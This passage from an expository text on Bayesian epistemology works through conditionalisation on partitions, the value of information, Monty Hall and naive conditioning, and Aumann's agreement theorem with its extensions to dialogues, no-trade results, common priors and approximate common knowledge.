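This holds for every partition and every event. By the definition of the posterior, p(C) × p(A | C) = p(A ∩ C) for each cell C. The cells divide A into non-overlapping pieces, so summing p(A ∩ C) over all the cells gives p(A). So although Anne can be certain that her probability for A will change to either 1/2 or 0, she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average. Liang remarks that if she did, she should have changed her mind already.

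Noisy signals fit into the same framework if the states also describe the signal. In another of Liang's examples, 1% of people have a medical condition, and a test comes out positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. There are four states, one for each combination of condition and result, and the tested person's partition has one cell for each result. The positive cell has probability 0.0095 + 0.0495 = 0.059, of which 0.0095 comes from people with the condition, so the posterior probability of having the condition after a positive result is about 16%. It is this low because people without the condition outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, even though a positive result is 19 times as likely for someone who has it.

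### Why the averages point to a partition

The averaging property fails for a listener who learns from a hen's clucking but never from its silence. Suppose the listener's prior probability that there is a hen in the yard is 1/2. A cluck raises it to 1, and silence leaves it at 1/2. If a cluck and silence are equally likely, the average posterior is 3/4, so the listener can expect to become more confident that there is a hen.

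Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, proves that this failure is no accident. He starts with any possibility correspondence P and any posteriors, without assuming that P gives a partition or that the agent conditionalises. He then imposes three conditions:

1. The posteriors average to the prior.
2. The agent gives probability 1 to the set of states it considers possible.
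3. The agent knows its own posteriors, so it has the same posteriors at every state it considers possible.

If every state has positive prior probability, it follows that P gives a partition and that the posteriors come from conditionalising on its cells.

Here is the proof for a finite set of states. Let T be the set of states at which the agent has the same posteriors as at ω. At a state in T, the agent considers only states in T possible, so it gives T probability 1. At a state outside T, it considers only states outside T possible, so it gives T probability 0. Now take any event E inside T, and let q be the agent's posterior for E at the states in T. Its posterior for E is 0 everywhere else, so its average posterior for E is q × p(T). This must equal the prior p(E), so q = p(E)/p(T), which is the result of conditionalising on T. The agent at ω gives P(ω) probability 1, so P(ω) has the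 same prior probability as T. Since P(ω) lies inside T and every state has positive probability, P(ω) = T. The sets T form a partition because "having the same posteriors" is an equivalence relation.

The listener violates the third condition as well as the first. When there is silence, the listener gives a hen probability 1/2 but also considers possible some states where that probability would be 1. Fukuda points out that a model of this kind can represent false beliefs, or agents unaware of their own ignorance, only if it drops at least one of these conditions.

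### More information never lowers the expected payoff

Suppose the agent chooses an action after learning its cell, and receives a payoff u(a, ω) that depends on the action a and the true state ω. In each cell C, it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior. This is also the action with the highest sum of p(ω) × u(a, ω) over the states in C, because the expected payoff is that sum divided by p(C), which is the same for every action.

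An agent with a finer partition then has at least as high an expected payoff as an agent with a coarser one. To prove this, take any cell D of the coarser partition, and let a* be the best action there. D is a union of cells of the finer partition, so the better-informed agent could take a* in all of them and do as well on D as the other agent. It chooses a different action in one of these cells only if that action has a higher sum there, so it does at least as well on D. Since this holds for every cell of the coarser partition, it does at least as well overall. The philosopher Janina Hosiasson proved a result of this kind in 1931, though the usual reference is a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good.

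Suppose a bet wins $3 if the card is a 3 or a 4 (event A) and loses $2 otherwise. An agent who gives A probability q expects to gain 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2 dollars, so accepts if q is greater than 2/5. An agent who sees both Anne's and Bob's signals has the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}, {9}, which is finer than either of theirs.

| Information | The agent accepts if the card is | Expected gain |
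|---|---|---|
| None | never | 0 |
| Bob's | never | 0 |
| Anne's | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | $2/9 |
| Both | 4 | $1/3 |

Bob's information alone is worthless here because none of his posteriors reaches 2/5. It is valuable when combined with Anne's because it separates the 4 from the lower numbers. However, the theorem is about averages, and more information can do harm at a particular state. If the card is a 3, Anne accepts the bet and wins $3, while the agent who also sees Bob's signal gives A probability 1/3 and declines.

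The theorem is closely related to the fact that posteriors average to the prior. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) treats information as a distribution of posteriors whose mean is the prior. Let V(q) be the highest expected payoff available to someone who gives A probability q. In the bet, V(q) is the larger of 0 and 5q − 2, so its graph is flat up to 2/5 and then rises. In general, the graph of V is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each action, so it can only bend upwards. The average of V over the posteriors is therefore never less than V at their average, which is the prior. Bob's posteriors, 0 and 1/3, both lie on the flat part of the graph, while Anne's lie on both sides of the bend.

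Neither Anne's partition nor Bob's is finer than the other, so which is more useful depends on the decision. If a bet wins $1 when the card is at most 3 and loses $1 otherwise, Bob expects to gain $1/3 and Anne only $2/9. The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it, every Bayesian, whatever their prior and aims, weakly prefers one source of information to another exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that one could produce the second's signals by adding noise to the first's. For two partitions of the same states, the second is a garbling of the first exactly when it is coarser.

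The theorem assumes that the information is free, that acquiring it does not change the payoffs (for example, by alerting an opponent), and that the agent processes it correctly. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) gives examples of agents who bet and lose on average because they misread what they learn.

### The sure-thing principle

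In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and also if he knew the Republican was. He concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage called the idea behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle. According to *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* (Samet, 2022), he left it informal because stating it exactly would have required a formal theory of knowledge, and none was available at the time.

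A version of this holds for probabilities. If A has the same probability q in each of several disjoint cells, then it has probability q in their union U. For each cell C, p(A ∩ C) = q × p(C). Adding these equations over the cells gives p(A ∩ U) = q × p(U), so p(A | U) = q. For example, Bob gives A probability 1/3 in both {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Two of the six cards in the union of these cells are in A, so its probability there is also 1/3.

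If the probability of A is the same given each cell, it is also the same given their union, provided the cells are disjoint. This can fail when they overlap. Suppose 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely and only 3 is in A. The probability of A is 1/2 given {1, 3} and 1/2 given {2, 3}, but 1/3 given their union {1, 2, 3}, because 3 is counted in both smaller sets and only once in the union.

Expected payoffs add up in the same way, so an action that is best in each of several disjoint cells is also best in their union. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) describes how Michael Bacharach extended the principle to decision rules of any kind. He required that if a rule prescribes the same decision for each of several disjoint events, it must also prescribe that decision for their union.

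Samet uses the partition model to restate the principle as advice to follow the better informed. Suppose Adam and Eve have the same interests. If Adam knows what Eve has decided and that she knows everything he knows, he should make the same decision. In the card example, suppose Carol learns only whether the card is at most 6. If it is, she knows that Bob's probability for A is 1/3, though she does not know which of his two cells he is in. Her probability should then also be 1/3, which is what she gets by conditionalising on {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

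### Monty Hall and the event of receiving a signal

An agent's cell contains the states that would have produced its signal. These may differ from the states at which the signal's literal content is true, because a message can be true at a state where nobody would have sent it. A Bayesian conditions on having received the message, but Geanakoplos suggests that most people are more inclined to take messages at face value. His example is an order to produce 100 widgets, from which a worker with enough time could infer a good deal about the boss's mood and the state of the business.

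The Monty Hall puzzle shows how much the difference can matter. According to *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), Selvin first posed it and Marilyn vos Savant later made it popular in her magazine column. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is and always opens one of the doors you didn't pick to reveal a goat. He opens door 3 and offers to let you switch to door 2.

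If the states are just the positions of the car, you seem to learn that the state is in {1, 2} when the host opens door 3, and you would have learned that it is in {1, 3} if the host had opened door 2. Conditionalising on {1, 2} gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each, so there is no reason to switch. Grünwald and Halpern call this naive conditioning in *Updating Probabilities* (2003). The sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} overlap, so they cannot be cells of a partition. The posteriors also fail to average to the prior, because door 1 would have probability 1/2 whichever door the host opened, while its prior probability is 1/3.

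To obtain a partition, we have to include the host's choice in the states. A state is then a pair consisting of the car's position and the door the host opens. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and we assume that he picks one at random. There are four possible states:

| Car | Door opened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
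| 3 | 2 | 1/3 |

Your cells are now {(1, 2), (3, 2)} and {(1, 3), (2, 3)}, which do not overlap. When the host opens door 3, you conditionalise on the second cell. That cell has probability 1/2, and the state in it with the car behind door 1 has probability 1/6. Door 1 therefore still has probability (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, and door 2 has probability 2/3, so you should switch.

If the host does not choose at random, the answer changes but the advice stays the same. Suppose he opens door 3 with probability r when the car is behind door 1. After he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is r/(1 + r), which is at most 1/2. It equals 1/2 only if r = 1, meaning that the host always opens door 3 when he can. In that case, he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so naive conditioning gives the wrong answer if he opens door 2.

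### When naive conditioning is safe

Grünwald and Halpern ask when an agent can ignore how the sender chooses messages and conditionalise only on a message's content. Suppose the agent receives the true message that the state is in U. The correct posterior of a state in U is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of receiving this message at that state. Naive conditioning makes it proportional to the prior alone. The two posteriors agree exactly when the message is equally likely at every state in U that has positive probability. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. In Monty Hall the condition fails for {1, 2}, because the host always opens door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but only half the time if it is behind door 1.

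Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds whatever the probabilities only if no two possible messages overlap. If there are exactly two possible messages and they overlap, it can hold for both only if the overlap has probability 0 or 1. With more messages, it can hold in special cases. For example, suppose the host opens one of the two doors with goats at random, even if it is the one you picked. If he opens door 3, he was equally likely to do so whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the naive answer of 1/2 is correct.

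The condition also holds if chance first selects a partition, independently of the state, and the agent then learns which cell of that partition contains the state. This happens if the host does not know where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and happens to reveal a goat. The naive answer is again correct. In all three versions you see a goat behind door 3, and whether the naive answer is correct depends only on the rule by which the host chose the door.

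In principle, then, the remedy is always to include the choice of message in the states, but Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that this can be difficult in practice. The usual story does not say how the host chooses when he has a choice, and in other cases it is unclear what the possible messages are. They discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, hears over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's area. To conditionalise on having received this message, she would need a probability for each message headquarters might have sent instead, and she is unlikely to have considered these before the call. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes rules for agents who do not know how the sender chooses. Philosophers also disagree about what exactly people should condition on, which the partition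 model settles by assumption.

### States with probability zero

Conditionalisation can never restore a state whose probability is zero, because it multiplies every remaining probability by the same number, which leaves zero at zero. Conditionalising first on C and then on D gives the same result as conditionalising once on C ∩ D, so further learning can only remove more states.

This does no harm if every state has a positive prior and the agent only learns truths, because the true state is then never removed. But Liang gives an example with three states in which state 1 has prior probability 0 and the others have 1/2 each. An agent whose cell is {1, 2} gives state 2 probability 1 but does not know that state 2 is the true state, because the cell also contains state 1. If state 1 were the true state, the agent would be certain of something false.

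False information causes the same problem even if the prior is positive everywhere. When Anne mishears a 9, as in the earlier example, she conditionalises on {5, 6, 7, 8}. If the dealer then turns the card over, she has to update on an event to which she now gives probability 0, and the formula yields 0/0. She could go back to her prior and start again without the mistaken report, but conditionalisation includes no way to withdraw a report. A model of what she should believe after such a surprise must include something besides her current probabilities, such as a ranking of the states she has ruled out.

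## The agreement theorem and the exchange of opinions

Anne and Bob start from the same prior, but when the card is a 1, she gives the event A = {3, 4} probability 1/2 and he gives it 1/3, because they have different information. Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, so they cannot "agree to disagree". He published the result "with some diffidence" because he considered it mathematically trivial once the framework was in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across it as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser Kenneth Arrow could believe it.

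### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Anne and Bob have a common prior p that gives every cell of both partitions positive probability. The theorem is that if it is common knowledge at some state that Anne's posterior for A is q₁ and Bob's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

For the proof, let R be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Since the posteriors are common knowledge, Anne's posterior is q₁ and Bob's is q₂ at every state in R. R is a union of Anne's cells, and A has probability q₁ in each of them. By the sure-thing principle for probabilities, an event that has the same conditional probability in each of several disjoint cells also has that probability in their union, so p(A | R) = q₁. R is also a union of Bob's cells, so the same argument gives p(A | R) = q₂. Hence q₁ = q₂.

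Common knowledge makes both posteriors constant over the whole of R. If Bob merely knew Anne's posterior, it would be constant over his cell, but his cell need not be a union of hers. The proof uses partitions because the sure-thing principle requires disjoint cells. Later work showed that the theorem still holds without negative introspection but can fail when beliefs are false. The common prior ensures that q₁ and q₂ both equal p(A | R). If Anne had the prior p₁ and Bob had p₂, the argument would show only that q₁ = p₁(A | R) and q₂ = p₂(A | R). Their posteriors would then differ by exactly as much as their priors do when conditioned on what they commonly know.

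### Knowing about a disagreement

Two people with a common prior can disagree and know that they disagree. Bonanno (2015) gives an example in a game theory textbook with five states, a to e, which have prior probabilities 2/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 2/8. The event is E = {b, c}.

| | Cells | Posterior for E in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Individual 1 | {a, b, c}, {d, e} | 1/2, 0 |
| Individual 2 | {a, b}, {c, d}, {e} | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |

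At state a, individual 1 gives E probability 1/2 and individual 2 gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior. Individual 1 considers a, b and c possible, and individual 2's posterior is 1/3 at all three. Individual 2 considers only a and b possible, and individual 1's posterior is 1/2 at both. But at c individual 2 would consider d possible, and at d individual 1's posterior is 0. Since individual 1 cannot rule out c, individual 1 does not know that individual 2 knows individual 1's posterior, so the disagreement is not common knowledge.

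Anne and Bob are in the same position when the card is a 1. Each knows the other's posterior for A, but Anne cannot rule out a 4. If the card were a 4, Bob could not rule out a 5, and if it were a 5, Anne's posterior for A would be 0.

The theorem also requires common knowledge of the exact probability each person assigns. Suppose Anne looks at a coin that has landed and Bob does not. It is then common knowledge that Bob gives heads probability 1/2 and that Anne gives it either 0 or 1, so it is common knowledge that they disagree. This is compatible with the theorem because Bob does not know whether Anne's probability is 0 or 1. Bonanno and Nehring's *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (1997) makes the same point with the expected value of a payment.

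### Announcing opinions in turn

If Anne and Bob know that they disagree, they have reason to reconsider, because each opinion is evidence about what its holder has seen. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied what happens when two people take turns announcing their posteriors and each updates on what the other just said. We assume it is common knowledge that both are truthful Bayesians.

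Suppose the card is a 1 and Bob speaks first.

| Announcement | Cards still publicly possible afterwards | What the speaker would have said at the cards just excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 0 |
| Anne: 1/2 | 1 to 4 | 0 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Anne: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | none excluded |

Anne learns nothing about the card from Bob's first announcement, since she already knew that it was at most 4. Bob learns nothing about it from her reply either. But when he repeats his figure of 1/3, she can rule out the 4, and she changes her mind. If the card had been a 4, Bob would initially have considered 4, 5 and 6 possible. Of these, Anne would have said 1/2 only at the 4, so Bob would have learned the card from her reply, and his next figure would have been 1.

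The process always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. Let H be the set of states at which both people would have made all the announcements made so far. Each new announcement either removes some states from H or leaves it unchanged. H cannot shrink forever, so eventually Anne and Bob each make an announcement that removes nothing. From then on they learn nothing and repeat themselves. Anne would announce the same figure q₁ at every state in H, and Bob would announce the same q₂. The parts of Anne's cells that lie in H do not overlap and together make up H, so the probability of A given H is q₁. By the same argument it is q₂, so q₁ = q₂. This is Aumann's proof with H in place of R.

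The argument also limits how long the process can take. An announcement that removes anything from H removes all that remains of at least one of the speaker's cells. Since the speaker's true cell always remains, someone with k cells can make at most k − 1 informative announcements. Anne and Bob have three cells each, so they can make at most four between them, and in the example they made three. With more cells, the exchange can go on for a long time without visible progress. For any n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which the two people give different figures, each repeats their own for n − 1 steps, and they agree at the next.

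How much someone should infer from another person's stated probability depends on what they know about that person's evidence. In Aumann's illustration, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately observes one toss. The one who sees heads assigns probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and the one who sees tails assigns it 1/3. Once they exchange these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But seeing three heads and one tail also leads to 2/3, and seeing one head and three tails leads to 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, it is no longer obvious how far each should move, and they may need several rounds of exchange.

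### Agreement, truth and pooled information

People who come to agree in this way need not come closer to the truth. Bonanno describes two scientists who initially give a hypothesis probability 75%. They run different experiments and tell each other only their updated probabilities, which are 12/14 and 15/21. After the first exchange these become 7/9 and 15/17, and after the second both are 7/9, or about 78%. The hypothesis is false in the example, so they end up slightly further from the truth than they began. This is possible because more information is guaranteed to help only on average.

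Two people who come to agree by exchanging opinions may not reach the probability they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose Anne and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own, and let A be the event that both coins show the same face. Whatever they see, both give A probability 1/2. This is common knowledge from the beginning, so they learn nothing by announcing it. If they showed each other the coins, the probability would become 0 or 1.

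Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare. If we choose the prior at random, then with probability 1 a single exchange brings both people to the posterior they would reach by pooling their information. Different cells almost always give different posteriors, so announcing a posterior reveals the cell. If Bob's coin landed heads 51% of the time, Anne would announce 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, and Bob would know what she had seen. The long exchange about the cards also depended on a coincidence, since two of Bob's cells gave exactly 1/3. In practice people round their probabilities, so such coincidences are probably more common than the theorem suggests.

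It is hard to tell whether speakers are rational just from the probabilities they announce. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could begin an exchange between two Bayesians with a common prior. The only restriction is that when one announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once.

Their proof works backwards from the last announcement. Suppose we already have a model that produces all the announcements except the first, and we want Anne to begin by saying b, where b is neither 0 nor 1. We add two states to each of her cells, one in A and one outside it, and choose their probabilities so that her posterior is b in every cell. Her announcement then reveals nothing. Bob can distinguish the added states from the old ones, and at an added state he also knows whether A is true, so he would announce 0 or 1. If he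 announces anything else, he publicly excludes all the added states, and the exchange continues as in the old model. (If he is supposed to say 0 or 1, the rest of the sequence just repeats that figure.)

In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. They gave the same opinion at first without having common knowledge of it. An argument in which nobody changes their opinion is therefore not enough to show that someone is irrational or that the priors differ. One would also have to know what information each person might have had.

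Bonanno and Nehring cite a 1990 paper by Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki, who found that groups of three or more people may fail to reach agreement if they send their figures privately from one person to another.

### Bets and trade

Differences of opinion seem to give people a reason to bet. Suppose Bob takes the other side of the earlier bet, in which Anne wins $3 if the card is a 3 or a 4 and loses $2 otherwise. When the card is a 1, Anne expects to gain 5 × 1/2 − 2 = $1/2, and Bob expects to gain 2 − 5 × 1/3 = $1/3. Each also knows that the other expects to gain.

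They should still not bet. Suppose the bet takes effect only if both accept. If the card is above 4, Anne is certain to lose, so she refuses. If Bob is in his middle cell, {4, 5, 6}, the bet can therefore take effect only if the card is a 4, in which case he loses $3, so he refuses too. If Anne is in her lowest cell, she can infer that Bob will accept only if the card is a 1, 2 or 3. In that case her chance of winning is 1/3 and she expects to lose $1/3, so she refuses, and no bet takes place whatever the card. Anne would have learned the same thing from Bob's willingness to bet as from his second announcement, that the card is not a 4.

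More generally, it cannot be common knowledge that both sides expect to gain from a bet. Let f(ω) be the amount Bob pays Anne at state ω, which is negative if she pays him. If it is common knowledge that Anne expects to gain, then the sum of p(ω) × f(ω) is positive over each of her cells in R, and hence over R. If it were also common knowledge that Bob expects to gain, the same sum would be negative over each of his cells in R, and hence over R, which is a contradiction.

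Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this in 1982 from bets to trade in general. People also trade for reasons unrelated to information, such as insurance. To exclude these reasons, Milgrom and Stokey assume that before the traders receive private information, they have reached an efficient allocation, meaning that no further trade could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Their theorem, as Bonanno and Nehring state it, is that it cannot be common knowledge that everyone wants to carry out a particular trade.

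To see why, suppose there were such a trade. Before receiving their information, the traders could have agreed to carry it out if the true state was in R and to do nothing otherwise. Each of them expects to gain from the trade in each of their cells in R, so they would also have expected to gain beforehand. But then the original allocation was not efficient.

Many economists take the theorem to mean that rational people cannot trade purely because they have different information. Much trade in financial markets looks speculative, so on this view either some traders have another motive, or the traders lack a common prior, common knowledge or correct reasoning. The theorem does not show which explanation is right.

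People in a market usually observe a price, not one another's opinions. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved in 1986 that common knowledge of a suitable summary of everyone's posteriors, such as their average, also implies that the posteriors are equal. Suppose the summary is the average, m. Take all probabilities and expectations conditional on R, and let xᵢ be agent i's posterior for A. Each xᵢ has an expected value equal to the probability of A, so that probability is m. In each of agent i's cells, A has probability xᵢ, so the expected value of xᵢ² equals the expected value of xᵢ counted only at states in A. Averaging this over the agents gives m times the probability of A, which is m². But the expected value of xᵢ² is greater than m² unless xᵢ is constant, so every agent's posterior must be m throughout R.

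### When is there a common prior?

If a finite model has no common prior, there is a bet that, at every state, everyone expects to win. Together with the previous result, this means a common prior exists exactly when there is no such bet.

For two agents, the proof is geometric. We can treat each probability distribution over the states as a point in space. The priors that could have led to Anne's posteriors are the weighted averages of those posteriors, so they form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The same holds for Bob. A common prior is a point in both sets. If there is no such point, a flat surface separates the sets. This surface corresponds to a payment f with a positive expected value under all of Anne's posteriors and a negative one under all of Bob's. If Bob pays Anne f, both expect to gain in every state.

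Bonanno gives an example with three states, a, b and c, and three individuals who have no common prior. Individual 1 can distinguish only a from the others, and considers b and c equally likely. Individual 2 can distinguish only c, and considers a and b equally likely. A common prior would therefore have to make all three states equally likely. But individual 3, who can distinguish only b, considers a three times as likely as c. We can exploit this disagreement with the following payments, which add up to zero at every state.

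| | a | b | c | Expected gain in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual 1 | $1 | −$6 | $7 | $1 in {a}, $0.50 in {b, c} |
| Individual 2 | −$4 | $5 | $1 | $0.50 in {a, b}, $1 in {c} |
| Individual 3 | $3 | $1 | −$8 | $0.25 in {a, c}, $1 in {b} |

Each individual expects to gain in every cell, so this is common knowledge.

In *How common are common priors?*, Hellman and Samet (2012) examine how demanding the common prior assumption is by fixing the partitions and varying the posteriors. For two agents and a meet with a single cell, the total number of cells is at most the number of states plus one. If the total reaches this maximum, any posteriors come from some common prior. If it is lower, only a negligible set of posteriors does. With nine cards the maximum is ten, but Anne and Bob have six cells between them, so posteriors chosen for them at random would almost certainly not come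 from a common prior.

The economist John Harsanyi defended the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against the assumption, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. He did not consider the evidence conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating their posteriors.

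Other critics ask what the common prior assumption means if there was never an earlier time when everyone had the same information. Bonanno and Nehring offer an interpretation that does not require such a time. They consider any aspect of a person's beliefs, such as the probability of an event, the expected value of a payment or the best action, provided that when two probability distributions agree in this aspect, any mixture of the two also agrees with them. They prove that two people's beliefs are compatible with a common prior exactly when there is no such aspect on which they agree to disagree. The assumption is then a claim about people's current beliefs, which makes it clearer but no easier to satisfy.

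### From probabilities to decisions

Aumann's proof uses only one fact about probability, the sure-thing principle. Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 independently extended the theorem to decisions of any kind. Suppose Anne and Bob use the same decision rule, and it obeys Bacharach's version of the sure-thing principle. If it is common knowledge that Anne will do a and Bob will do b, then the rule prescribes a in each of Anne's cells in R, so it prescribes a for R. By the same argument applied to Bob's cells, it prescribes b for R, so a and b are the same.

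Aumann illustrated this with a story he attributed to Bacharach. Two detectives from the same police school would reach the same conclusion from the same clues, but they investigate a murder separately. The night before they have to decide, they meet and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but nothing about their clues. If their plans are now common knowledge, they must plan to arrest the same person.

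Moses and Nachum objected in 1990 that Bacharach's principle is much stronger than it looks. Their counterexample, which Bonanno and Nehring retell, has three suspects, X, Y and Z. A detective who knows who did it charges that person. One who has ruled out exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and one who has ruled out nobody makes no arrest. Detective Maigret has no clues. Detective Columbo has ruled out either Y or Z, and Maigret does not know which.

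| State | Culprit | Ruled out by Columbo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z |
| 3 | X | Y |
| 4 | Z | Y |

Columbo's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and he arrests X in both. Maigret has a single cell containing all four states, and makes no arrest. Their decisions are common knowledge, so they agree to disagree. The rule violates Bacharach's principle, which requires it to prescribe arresting X for the union of Columbo's cells, which is Maigret's cell.

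Moses and Nachum deny that this makes the rule unreasonable. To apply the principle, Columbo would have to consider what he would do with Maigret's information, which he could not possibly have. Maigret knows that Columbo has ruled out either Y or Z, but Maigret has ruled out neither. If Columbo knew only what Maigret knows, he would know that he had ruled out one of them, and by negative introspection he would also know that he had ruled out neither. In their view, taking the union of two states of knowledge "simply does not result in a state of knowledge at all".

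Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, shows that the problem arises in every partition model. Suppose an agent knows a fact at one state but not at another. Then at the second state it knows something it does not know at the first, namely that it does not know the fact. So an agent never simply knows more at one state than at another. We can, however, compare two agents' knowledge at the same state. Samet therefore replaces Bacharach's principle with the advice that Adam should follow the better-informed Eve, which requires only such a comparison.

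This principle alone does not guarantee agreement, because it does not apply if neither agent ever knows that the other is at least as well informed. Samet adds a requirement about a hypothetical extra agent, the "epistemic dummy". Every other agent always knows at least as much as the dummy, who in the detective story is a colleague whose only source of information is television. For any partition the dummy could have, it must be possible to give the dummy decisions that satisfy the principle without changing anyone else's.

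To prove the theorem, let the dummy's partition be the meet of the agents' partitions. If the agents' decisions are common knowledge, the dummy knows them all, and knows that every agent is at least as well informed as the dummy. The dummy must therefore make the same decision as each agent, so the agents' decisions are all the same. Aumann's theorem is a special case, since the dummy can always conditionalise on the common prior.

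Samet's principle implies that Maigret makes a mistake in the counterexample. He knows that Columbo is better informed and will arrest X, so he should do the same. This seems right, because if arresting X is the best decision when only Y has been ruled out, and also when only Z has, then a detective who knows that his colleague has ruled out one of them can arrest X without knowing which. Maigret's rule depends only on which suspects he can rule out himself.

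### Almost common knowledge

People rarely have common knowledge in the strict sense, so it matters whether the theorem holds approximately when they come close. Two people can disagree by a fixed amount however many levels of mutual knowledge they have, so having many levels is not close enough. Dov Monderer and Samet proposed a better approximation in 1989. An agent p-believes an event if its posterior for the event is at least p, where p is now a fixed number such as 0.95. An event E is common p-belief if there is a true event F such that, whenever F occurs, everyone p-believes both F and E. F corresponds to the public event in the definition of common knowledge.

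Monderer and Samet proved that if two agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, these posteriors must be close. Zvika Neeman improved the bound in 1996, showing that they differ by at most 1 − p. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) also presents Neeman's version.

To see why, let p be 0.95, and let s be the probability of A given F. Anne's posterior for A is q₁ in every cell where she gives F probability at least 0.95, so q₁ is also the probability of A given the union of those cells. At least 95% of the union's probability lies in F, where A has probability s. The rest could lie entirely inside A or entirely outside it, so q₁ is between 0.95s and 0.95s + 0.05. The same bounds hold for Bob's posterior q₂, so the two posteriors differ by at most 0.05.

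The difference can equal the bound. Suppose 5% of lottery tickets win, and Anne learns whether a particular ticket has won but Bob does not. If it has lost, Anne assigns probability 0 to a win and Bob assigns 0.05. Whenever the ticket has lost, Anne knows this and Bob believes it with probability 0.95, so their posteriors are common 0.95-belief. These posteriors differ by 0.05.

Common p-belief is also useful in game theory. Kambhampati (2025) argues in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* that it is the appropriate way to relax common knowledge if small changes in the players' information are to have only small effects on what they can earn in approximate equilibrium.

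Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, take a different approach, which also covers continuous information such as measurements. Their definition allows two kinds of error. E is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if B is nearly public and nearly contained in E. More precisely, for each agent there must be an event that the agent can always tell has occurred or not, and that differs from B by a set whose probability is at most δ times that of B. The part of B outside E may have at most ε times the probability of B. If both numbers are zero, this is ordinary common knowledge. If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1 and two agents' posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge, then the posteriors differ by at most

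(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ)

In the lottery example, let B be the event that the ticket has lost. Anne can always tell whether B has occurred, so only Bob's information introduces an error. The closest event he can always recognise is the set of all states, which differs from B by 0.05, so δ = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19 and ε = 0. The bound is then 0.1, which is twice the actual difference and looser than Neeman's bound.

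Another advantage of the new theorem is that it still applies when the agents know only the ranges in which their posteriors lie. If those ranges are common knowledge in the ordinary sense, they must overlap. Pawlowitsch and colleagues also show that their definition, like that of common knowledge, can be restated as a series of levels. They extend the results on exchanging opinions to noisy communication.

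Pacuit and Yang investigate which properties of probability the approximate theorem needs. They replace probabilities with plausibility values, which need not be numbers or always be comparable. To measure disagreement, they need a way of adding these values. They also need a version of the sure-thing principle: if the plausibility of an event lies between two bounds given each of several disjoint sets, it must lie between the same bounds given their union. One version of their theorem also assumes a form of multiplication, and another replaces this with conditions on which values are comparable. The results cover several alternatives to ordinary probability, including systems that rank hypotheses by priority and use the lower-ranked ones only when the higher ones have been ruled out.

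The agreement theorem also has a version for quantum mechanics, where a measurement can disturb the property that the observers are interested in. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa, 2026) proves that two observers cannot agree to disagree if their measurements commute with each other and with the property, so that the order of measurement makes no difference. It also proves that they sometimes can if one observer's measurement does not commute with the property.

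## Agents who ignore their own ignorance, 1985 to 1990

Aumann's theorem assumes that people can always tell when they do not know something. This is a strong assumption, called negative introspection, and his proof depends on it because it uses cells that do not overlap. In 1985 Michael Bacharach derived Aumann's partitions from axioms of epistemic logic, and pointed out that dropping negative introspection leaves a more general kind of model. Hyun Song Shin then studied such models in more detail. He suggested that truth and positive introspection are the only properties we should expect of someone who knows things by deducing them from axioms.

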